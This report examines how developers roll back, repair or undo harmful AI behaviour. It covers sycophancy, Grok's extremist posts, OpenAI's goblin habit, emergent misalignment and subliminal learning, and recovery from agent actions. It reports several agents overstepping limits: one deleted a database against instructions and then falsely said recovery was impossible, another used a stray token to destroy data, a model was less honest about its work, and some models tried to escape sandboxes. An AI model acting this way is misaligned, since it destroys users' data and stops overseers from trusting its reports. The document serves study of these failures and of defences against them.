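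O'Brien and colleagues divide incident response into four stages adapted from cybersecurity. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting, decides who may act, and agrees on fallbacks with customers. During monitoring and analysis, it watches the live model and separates real incidents from false alarms. During execution, it contains the harm and then works on the cause, while customers switch to their fallbacks. Recovery and follow-up includes testing the repaired model, preferably with outside testers, before anyone authorises its return. Under this scheme, OpenAI would have treated GG's return as a launch and tested it like one, if necessary after the emergency had passed.

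The paper's discussion of emergency shutdown starts with nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts, where stopping everything can keep a fault from becoming a disaster. The most senior person need not give the order to stop. Any worker on Toyota's production line could pull a cord to halt production, and in the hijacking scenario the head of the security team turns the model off at night while the chief executive is asleep. Some triggers can be automatic, but the example in that scenario, a 3% limit on answers that users mark as unsatisfactory, would probably have missed HH, because the users who tried it before launch preferred its answers.

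Shutdown is also the most disruptive option. It can break other companies' products, drive customers to competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days, when little depended on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to pull a model as more businesses rely on it. They also doubt whether their measures suit slow social harms that never produce a clear incident. Flattery is often that kind of harm, and none of these restrictions helps until someone notices it.

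### What OpenAI has adopted since

OpenAI has adopted several of these ideas, mostly at the launch stage. After the GPT-4o episode, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. Its list of changes does not include a way to choose or test the version to go back to. In October 2025, OpenAI published results for an updated GPT-5, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, and added sets of tests, including one for emotional reliance.

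It also restricted a live service. From September 2025, ChatGPT could move a sensitive conversation to a different model partway through, whichever model the user had picked. Users keep their preferred model for tasks such as recipes and spreadsheets, and a more cautious model responds when they show signs of acute distress. This depends on software recognising the distress, but it is far more selective than a rollback.

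Newer models still have the fault. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns of conversation, recorded the most severe grade of failure in 50 of 390 conversations with GPT-5.6-Sol and 12 of 390 with GPT-6-Astra. A prompt that steered models towards facts reduced sycophancy in every model tested, but it also raised Grok 4.6's failure rate from 26% to 40% on a separate measure of whether a model gives people the support their situation warrants. A quick change to the system prompt, like the one OpenAI made that Sunday night, can introduce a new fault. Since every available model flatters some people, a known-good version has to be one whose failure rate is below an agreed limit.

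### Users who want the old model back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. This was the second time the company had brought the model back, and this time it had just found in its own tests that GPT-5 was much less sycophantic.

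*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from roughly the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Many people were angry that OpenAI had taken away the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the protesters felt but not how common those feelings were.

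Such attachment may be part of the danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its withdrawal. If so, the users it affects most will resist its withdrawal most strongly. But it would be unfair to dismiss every complaint as a symptom of attachment. One creative professional in Lai's sample called the loss of GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business". Many of the 61,846 posts that Wu collected from August 2025 to March 2026 questioned whether the replacements did the same job, or whether OpenAI had made its decisions fairly.

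OpenAI had commercial reasons to listen. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees in October 2025 that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. By then, OpenAI (2026) said, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, but with hundreds of millions of daily users, that is still hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users protested again, partly over the newer model's colder personality. Nine months later, Blake (2026) reported much the same reaction to the retirement of GPT-5.6, although few people had likened losing that model to a friend's death.

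Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argues that users should get at least several months' notice before a model is retired, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm. That seems reasonable for a model that is just old. But GPT-4o was useful to many people and dangerous to a few, who would have remained exposed during a notice period that long. A developer can partly avoid this conflict by moving only sensitive conversations to another model, which lets it act at once on the risky cases and retire the old model slowly for everyone else. But users resented that too. Wu lists the switching among the grievances of the #Keep4o movement, since people who had chosen GPT-4o could find themselves talking to a different model.

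### What else a reversal can break

Businesses build products around the behaviour of a particular model. On 23 October 2026 OpenAI switched off several old versions of GPT-4 and o1 in its API. Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) warned that software still calling them would need a different model. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) notes that OpenAI would also switch off the versions customers had fine-tuned. Those customers knew the date at least two weeks ahead, but in an emergency they might have only hours to switch.

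O'Brien and colleagues therefore want customers in critical fields to arrange a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. An older model is not always an adequate fallback. If it has a shorter context window, for example, it cannot accept the longest prompts that worked with the newer one. For planned changes, OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets organisations keep using some older models for a limited time while they adapt.

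A rollback can also remove protections. The GPT-5 system card describes training models to ignore prompt injections, which are malicious instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or other material the model reads. Going back to weights from before such training restores the old vulnerability along with the old personality. OpenAI's update of 3 October 2025 taught GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. If that update had also made the model sycophantic, a rollback would have undone both changes. Filters that run outside the model can stay in place during a rollback, which is a good reason not to rely on training alone.

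A team rushing to roll back a model can easily lose evidence. Investigators need the exact weights, system prompt and settings that produced the behaviour, and the conversations in which it appeared. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt on Sunday and began changing the model on Monday, so it is hard to tell from those days' traffic how much each step helped. A team can save copies of the weights, prompt, settings and conversations before it changes anything, and this need not delay the rollback.

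### Weights that nobody can recall

All of this assumes the developer still controls the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their framework, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can ignore the restrictions. The same applies to stolen weights. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that want to run them on their own equipment. If either model behaved harmfully, OpenAI could release a better version and urge people to switch, but could not force them to do so.

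O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale AI services run in data centres belonging to a few cloud companies, which could refuse to host a dangerous model. The model would then reach fewer people, but copies on private machines would keep working.

Some of GPT-4o's supporters are now asking for this kind of permanence. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes an October 2026 proposal that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. The proposal's author argues that OpenAI would then no longer have to keep the model running. But OpenAI could also no longer adjust the system prompt for everyone, send riskier conversations to another model, or withdraw GPT-4o again.

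## Can a behaviour be removed once training has produced it?

A developer that cannot go back to an earlier model, or would lose too much by doing so, has to repair the current one. It can delete a faulty instruction, but it cannot remove a habit learned in training the same way, because the weights that produce the habit also produce everything else the model does.

### Grok's outdated instructions

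In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and made sweeping claims about people with Jewish surnames. xAI traced this to a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update unexpectedly restored a set of outdated instructions, according to a company statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes one instruction that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another instruction was to understand the tone and context of the post Grok was answering. xAI said the update made Grok amplify extremist views from users' posts.

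The update was live for 16 hours. xAI began by deleting posts. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's announcement that it had acted to stop hate speech before Grok posted it. On the evening of 8 July, the company froze Grok's account on X, although people could still talk to the chatbot privately. The company then removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

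If that account is complete, xAI corrected the cause by deleting some text, and it could check the repair by giving Grok the same posts with and without the old instructions. But *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Although xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model, Musk seemed to blame the model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes his post of 12 July, in which he said he had spent several hours on the system prompt but found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He may have meant Grok's political slant in general rather than its behaviour in those 16 hours.

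Both explanations could be true, since the same instruction can be harmless with one set of weights and harmful with another. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested almost the same words about political correctness on three versions of GPT-4.1. The ordinary model and a version trained on secure code behaved well. A version trained on insecure code, under a prompt that called it malicious and evil, often gave harmful answers to everyday questions. The experiment did not involve Grok, so it cannot show which explanation is right, but it shows why deleting an instruction may remove only the trigger and leave a tendency in the weights that another prompt could bring out.

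### Where the goblins came from

The best-documented habit that training has produced is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several of the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first clearly saw ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1, though the habit may have started earlier. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this especially alarming, because one goblin in an answer can be charming and no evaluation score had dropped.

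Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found them concentrated in Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. The mentions should have been spread more evenly if the model had simply picked up a trend from the internet.

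The prompt partly explained the whimsy, but mentions of the creatures had also been growing from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the model's answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with a goblin or gremlin and some without. One reward signal stood out because it scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI had designed it to encourage the Nerdy personality and had not intended it to reward mentions of creatures.

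That still did not explain why goblins appeared for people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so it tracked the mentions over the course of training with and without that prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model in general, and described a loop that could reinforce it:

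1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal tic.
3. The tic appears more often in the answers the model writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns by imitating good responses.
5. The model becomes even more likely to produce the tic.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, reproduced the spread in two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each copy of a model to mention goblins under one of 15 system prompts, then tested it under the others. Copies trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins under almost all the other prompts, while copies trained under some more distinctive prompts mostly did so only under their own. The pattern held for three other behaviours, including sycophancy.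 The behaviour spread more widely when the model's internal state under the training prompt was closer to its state with no system prompt, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models. The copies learned by imitation rather than from a reward, so the experiment does not fully replicate what happened at OpenAI.

A further experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests one reason the goblin habit might have spread beyond the Nerdy prompt, even if that result alone would lead one to expect such a distinctive prompt to contain it. They first trained a model to respond under a "playful" prompt as it would under no prompt. When they then trained it to be sycophantic under the playful prompt, the gap between its sycophancy there and elsewhere was 5.6 percentage points, compared with 26 without the earlier training. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, so a habit that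 would once have been confined to one prompt may later spread to others.

### GPT-5.5 inherits the habit

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI searched the model's fine-tuning data and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

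A language model's answers can be used to train its successor, so a fault can persist after the model that had it, the personality that started it and the reward that caused it are gone. Outage response has no close equivalent. When Cloudflare deletes a bad configuration file, the fault doesn't pass to the next file. If a team finds the cause of a model's fault after the next model has begun training, it must restart the training, change the data partway through, or release the model with the fault and manage it.

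OpenAI removed one such behaviour, GPT-5.5's talk of goblins, by adding an instruction against it. Its employees had noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found the instruction in a prompt that OpenAI had published with Codex's code. The instruction also covers gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

### Suppression and correction

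A prompt instruction against a behaviour suppresses it, making it appear less often but leaving its cause in place. Filters on a model's answers do the same. Correcting the cause of a trained behaviour takes new rewards, cleaner data or changed weights. The overnight change to GPT-4o's prompt in April 2025 was suppression. Deleting the word limit from Claude Code's prompt did correct the cause, because the instruction itself was the fault.

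Suppression is quick and probably enough for goblins, but it is weaker against a strongly trained behaviour. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100% when it had no system prompt. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests lowered the rate to 26.2%. The model without this training accepted none when given the same prompt.

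Suppression also has to be applied in every product that uses the model. OpenAI put its ban in the instructions for Codex, so another product built on GPT-5.5 would need its own.

Each repair calls for a different test.

| Repair | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Add an instruction | Codex's ban on creatures | Count the behaviour with and without the instruction, in long sessions and in other products |
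| Filter the output | xAI's block on hate speech | Count the harmful posts it misses and the harmless ones it stops |
| Change the reward | Removing the reward that favoured goblins | Score matched pairs of answers, with and without creatures, using the new rewards |
| Clean the data | Filtering out examples with creature words | Train a small model on the cleaned data and see whether it picks up the habit |
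| Retrain the model | A successor trained on the new rewards and data | Count the behaviour with no instruction against it, and again under the old Nerdy prompt |

OpenAI published a short command that starts Codex with the instruction banning goblins removed, so any user can test what the model's weights produce without that instruction.

### A few good examples can reverse a lot of bad ones

To remove a harmful behaviour, a developer would want to change the model's weights without retraining it from scratch. The most encouraging evidence that this can work comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice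 when people asked about other things.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this and found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features, to see what had changed inside the models. One feature, which responded to toxic speech from morally dubious characters, had become more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models stopped most of their misbehaviour. The researchers think a model learns to imitate many sorts of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the villainous ones, which then turn up in other conversations.

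To try to reverse the damage, the team then took the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the figure to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

The model retrained on secure code ended up less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from the original subject reverses the bad training more effectively, while good data from other subjects mainly suppresses its spread. When they tested a wider range of misbehaviour, every kind declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. They also warn that the result applies to this type of misalignment and does not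 show that light retraining can fix everything.

Others have since confirmed part of this. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models, and adjusting single features brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of misaligned behaviour. These adjustments are made while the model is running, so they are another form of suppression. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that blocks the features during training instead. It prevented emergent misalignment during one pass through the bad data, but the misalignment returned when training continued, apparently because the same behaviour developed through other internal routes.

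Stopping training early may be easier than removing a behaviour afterwards. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) finds that in most cases a developer can halt training before emergent misalignment appears and keep over 90% of the skill it was training for. Reckless medical advice was the exception, because the misalignment emerged early and could not be separated from the task. Developers also need to watch more than one measure, since only 5 of the 15 cases in which training did some harm showed both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness.

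### What the good examples leave behind

Research in 2026 has mostly made the quick repair look less complete. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the sequence with GPT-4o, training it first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. On the standard questions, the model then looked almost perfectly well behaved. But when the same questions came with a system prompt telling it to format its answer as Python code, a cue from the insecure-code training, misaligned answers became about ten times more common, at 0.41%, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

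That is roughly ten bad answers in 2,400, far fewer than the model gave before the repair, and they came mainly from two of the eight questions. But coding is one of the most common uses of these models, so the cue would not be rare.

Diluting bad data with good leaves more of the harmful behaviour in place. When insecure code made up 20% of the training examples and ordinary conversation the rest, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the Python prompt and hardly ever without it. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes. The model responded normally to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but when the remark was about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A company that had unknowingly trained on some bad material would be in much the same position, and its standard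 tests would not reveal the problem.

A retrained model may also relapse more easily. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained small models on misaligned data, reversed the effect with good data, and then trained them on the misaligned data again. For the last stage, they chose versions whose scores matched the model's original level as closely as possible. The misbehaviour still came back faster than it had first appeared, and faster still when the first round of bad training had been longer. They advise developers not to judge such a repair by behaviour alone. Earlier training in good behaviour likewise makes that behaviour quicker to restore.

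Some of the early evidence for easy repair probably came from a quirk in the training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. The model seemed to recover after just 40 safe examples and to resist attempts to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the repaired model again. They tested a single model, mostly on one subject, so this does not overturn OpenAI's result. Still, anyone reporting a quick fix should check that the good and bad examples don't also differ in some unrelated way, such as length.

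### Can a filter clean the data?

OpenAI's correction for later models depended partly on filtering creature words out of the training data. Filtering removes the word "goblin" but may not remove every trace of a model's preference for goblins.

The reason for doubt is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats, though this data never mentions them. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the teacher and student must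 start from the same initial model. A company that trains a new version of a model on an old version's answers could easily meet this condition.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tried to block such traits by banning the text that carried them. They told a small model that it loved snails and asked it for lists of numbers. When they banned all digits, the word "snail" made up 1.9% of the items it wrote. When they banned the word, fragments such as "sna" made up 2.6%, and when they banned the word's first three letters, two-letter fragments made up 2.4%. A neutral model wrote almost none of these.

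The bans still helped. The widest one cut the preference passed on to a student to about a quarter of its previous level, even though the teacher's output remained almost as distinctive as before. Kim and Choi also halved the transfer by intervening on the small circuit inside the teacher that wrote the trait into its output. Bans worked better when the teacher had acquired its preference through fine-tuning rather than from a prompt. In those models the trait was little more than a tendency to produce the start of the animal's name, so banning that fragment blocked the transfer. The goblin habit also came from training, which is encouraging for OpenAI's filter, but it had spread to raccoons and pigeons, so it was more than a tendency to produce one word.

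A reward can also pass a hidden preference from one model to another. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes experiments in which a student model wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored them. In 17 of the 46 set-ups that passed the experiment's checks, the student's own preferences moved towards the judge's animal. The shifts were tiny and mostly did not change the animal a student named, although some judges that liked rude or harsh answers did affect how their students answered. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges. This supports OpenAI's decision to remove the faulty reward as well as filter the words.

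Subliminal learning may not happen in commercial training. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It was also fragile. One student said "wolf" in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training and in 12.9% when it had none, compared with 8.9% before training. Cloud and colleagues did find the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains a model. A word filter is worth using, but a developer should train a model on the filtered data and test it before relying on the filter.

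### When is a behaviour gone?

Removing a behaviour means reducing it to an acceptable rate, not eliminating every instance. A user writing a fantasy game should still get goblins, and OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" in its data were legitimate. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) argues that raw counts cannot identify a tic, and that the test is whether a word is too common for its kind of text. For a verbal habit like this, the target is the rate in a comparable model that never had it. No such model exists for sycophancy, so the target has to be an agreed limit.

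A developer then needs enough answers to tell whether it has met the target. Dubiński and colleagues' standard test collects 100 answers to each of eight questions. If none of the 800 answers is bad, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/800, or 0.37%. The rate they found with the Python prompt was 0.41%, so a single run with no bad answers would barely have ruled that rate out, even if it had included the prompt.

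Collecting more answers to the same questions would not have helped much, because the remaining misbehaviour depended on a cue. The tests therefore need prompts that resemble the bad training. In the goblin case, the developer would give each new model the retired Nerdy prompt, which users can no longer select. Outsiders can rarely design such tests, because only the developer knows what the training data and rewards looked like.

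For a dangerous behaviour, two further checks seem worth doing. A developer can retrain a copy of the repaired model on a little of the bad data and see whether it picks up the behaviour faster than a model that never had it. The developer can also measure the model's internal features. Wang and colleagues found that a feature linked to toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. If that feature stayed unusually active after a repair, the repair would be doubtful even if the model's answers looked good. A normal level would be weaker evidence that the repair had worked, because the behaviour may not depend on that feature alone.

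A company doesn't need to take all these steps for a fault like the goblins. For a model that encouraged delusions or deceived its users, they would be the minimum for a claim that the fault is gone from the weights, and the claim would hold only for that version. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become less lazy. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model had also become less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

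## What can be undone when an AI agent has already acted?

Replacing or retraining a model does not undo what it has already done. An agent may have deleted data, sent messages, made payments, changed code or saved false notes to a memory that later sessions will read. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, notes that a rollback restores an agent's configuration, but some actions in the outside world cannot be reversed.

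Recovery therefore involves both the agent and the things it has changed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context, beliefs and collected information from the state of the world around it, because the two roll back differently. If an operator resets an agent to a point before it made a payment, the agent has no record of paying and may pay again. ACRFence, a system described in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), limits such retries by recording irreversible actions. The opposite mistake is to reverse the payment but leave the agent's memory unchanged, so that the agent carries on as though the bill were settled.

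### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if someone can put things back exactly as they were. For example, if an agent overwrites a private file, the file's owner can restore a snapshot, a copy saved earlier. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent concerned can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

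A compensable action has lasting effects that a second action can offset. A shop can refund a mistaken payment, but the customer's statement will show both the charge and the refund, and the customer may have been short of money before the refund arrived. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate apps through their screens, gives the example of sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification.

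An irreversible action is one that cannot be undone, such as disclosing a secret. If an agent posts a password online, the account holder can delete the post and change the password to prevent further use, but this does not undo anything a stranger has already done with it. Some secrets, such as a medical history, cannot be changed.

In a September 2026 case, OpenAI's agents had posted links on other websites to 53 images from ChatGPT users without the company's knowledge, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026). The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) reports that the links were not publicly accessible and that most of the images have since been removed. Removing an image limits further exposure, but it doesn't delete copies people have already saved.

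The same action can fall into different classes depending on the circumstances. Deleting a file, for example, is reversible only if a copy exists. An action can also become harder to undo as other people keep working. In one set of experiments, Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, simulated a later edit by someone else, and then restored the original snapshot. This returned the file exactly to its starting state but erased the later edit. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one, kept the later edit if it was in a separate paragraph. If the edits overlapped, the merge left the conflict unresolved.

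### Undoing several actions in order

Transactions are the standard way for databases to handle a task that fails halfway. A transaction groups changes so that either all take effect or none do. If a bank transfer fails after the money has left one account, the database cancels the withdrawal before anyone else sees it. Transactions work poorly for tasks that last for hours or involve several companies' systems, because other people will see and use the intermediate results.

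In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way round this, which they called a saga. A saga divides a long task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs each with a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂, …, which offsets its effect. If the task fails after step k, the system runs the compensating transactions in reverse:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁

Several systems now apply the idea to AI agents, and *POLAR* (2026) describes two. SagaLLM works out the compensating actions when it plans a task, and STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions for a separate "Undo Agent" to reverse.

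Suppose a customer asks a small shop for the price of a £120 lamp, and the shop's agent mistakes the question for an order. It adds the order to a shared file, charges the customer's card and emails a confirmation. Ten minutes later a colleague adds another order to the same file, and then the owner notices the mistake. She first stops the agent, then works backwards from its last action.

| Agent's action, latest first | How the owner undoes it | What remains |
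|---|---|---|
| Emailed a confirmation | Sends a correction and promises a refund | The customer has read the first email and may have acted on it |
| Charged £120 to the card | Refunds £120 | Two entries on the statement, and perhaps a bank fee |
| Added an order to the file | Deletes that order and keeps the colleague's | Nothing, unless someone has already packed the lamp |

She works in reverse because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If she deleted the order first, she might lose the record of which payment to refund. She might act out of sequence to prevent further harm, for instance by putting the order on hold at once if the warehouse is about to ship it. Restoring the whole file from that morning's snapshot would also erase her colleague's order.

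Software can do some of this automatically. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs every tool call before it runs and, after an error, runs the compensating actions. If it can't find one for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. In the shop, if nobody had specified a compensation for sending email, the customer would never receive a correction. The system also has to detect that something is wrong, but here the payment and the email both went through without an error. Developers can write prompts that check for mistakes of meaning, but such a check would have to recognise that the customer had only asked a question.

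*Task-State Governance* puts more emphasis on telling the user what can't be undone. Before a rollback, its interface shows which steps the rollback would restore and marks the effects it can't compensate for automatically.

### Three deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the online community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted his live production database. According to his posts, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback could not restore it. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and reported on 19 July that it had worked.

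Fortune (2025) also reports that Lemkin got the data back, but describes the recovery as manual. The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that lists "any database changes" among the things it reverses. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also said that the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. If Lemkin had believed the agent's false statement about recovery and abandoned the data, the loss could have become permanent. He had some reason to doubt the statement because, by his account, the agent had already been inventing data and reports.

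*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes how Alexey Grigorev lost a database on 26 February 2026. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores from DataTalks.Club's online courses. Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources using a state file that records what exists. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing system as missing and began to create a second one. Grigorev stopped it and asked Claude Code to delete only the duplicates.

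While the agent was working, Grigorev copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real system. It then proposed Terraform's destroy command as a cleaner way to finish. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run, and the command deleted the live database, its servers and all the snapshots he could see. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the system, found a snapshot he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev says that AWS restored everything, and one table alone had 1,943,200 rows. AWS normally took his snapshots at 2 a.m., and the deletion happened at about 11 p.m., so a regular snapshot would have missed most of that day's work.

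The PocketOS deletion two months later began with a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. Founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do this, it used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete production data. When he asked the agent to explain, it said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

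More than 30 hours later, Railway, the hosting company, still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping car rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The payment company Stripe was still billing newer customers whose accounts no longer existed in the restored database. Crane expected fixing that mismatch alone to take weeks.

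Railway eventually recovered all the deleted data, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. But PocketOS's customers had kept working, so someone would still have had to combine the recovered records with the bookings made and rebuilt since the deletion.

In all three cases, the data survived in a copy the agent had not destroyed, although the owner at first had reason to think no recent copy was left. Anyone in the same position should stop the agent, avoid overwriting anything, and ask the hosting company for help before concluding that the data is gone. Three well-publicised recoveries do not show how often this works.

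### What did "tens of thousands of incidents" count?

News reports in September 2026 suggested that incidents involving agents were very common. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article, described "a summer punctuated by reports of AI systems industrywide going rogue". That phrase describes news coverage and is not a count of incidents. The figure of tens of thousands comes from *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published two days before the *Journal* article.

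Citing unnamed sources, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. An incident is any step by a model that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing a guardrail, hijacking a website or escaping a sandbox (a closed test environment). The total covers both internal tests and real use, and includes failed attempts. In some of the tests, the companies deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm, and Mills gives no separate figure for those that did.

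Developers do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents. In one test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 a task designed to be impossible to solve from inside its sandbox, and the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

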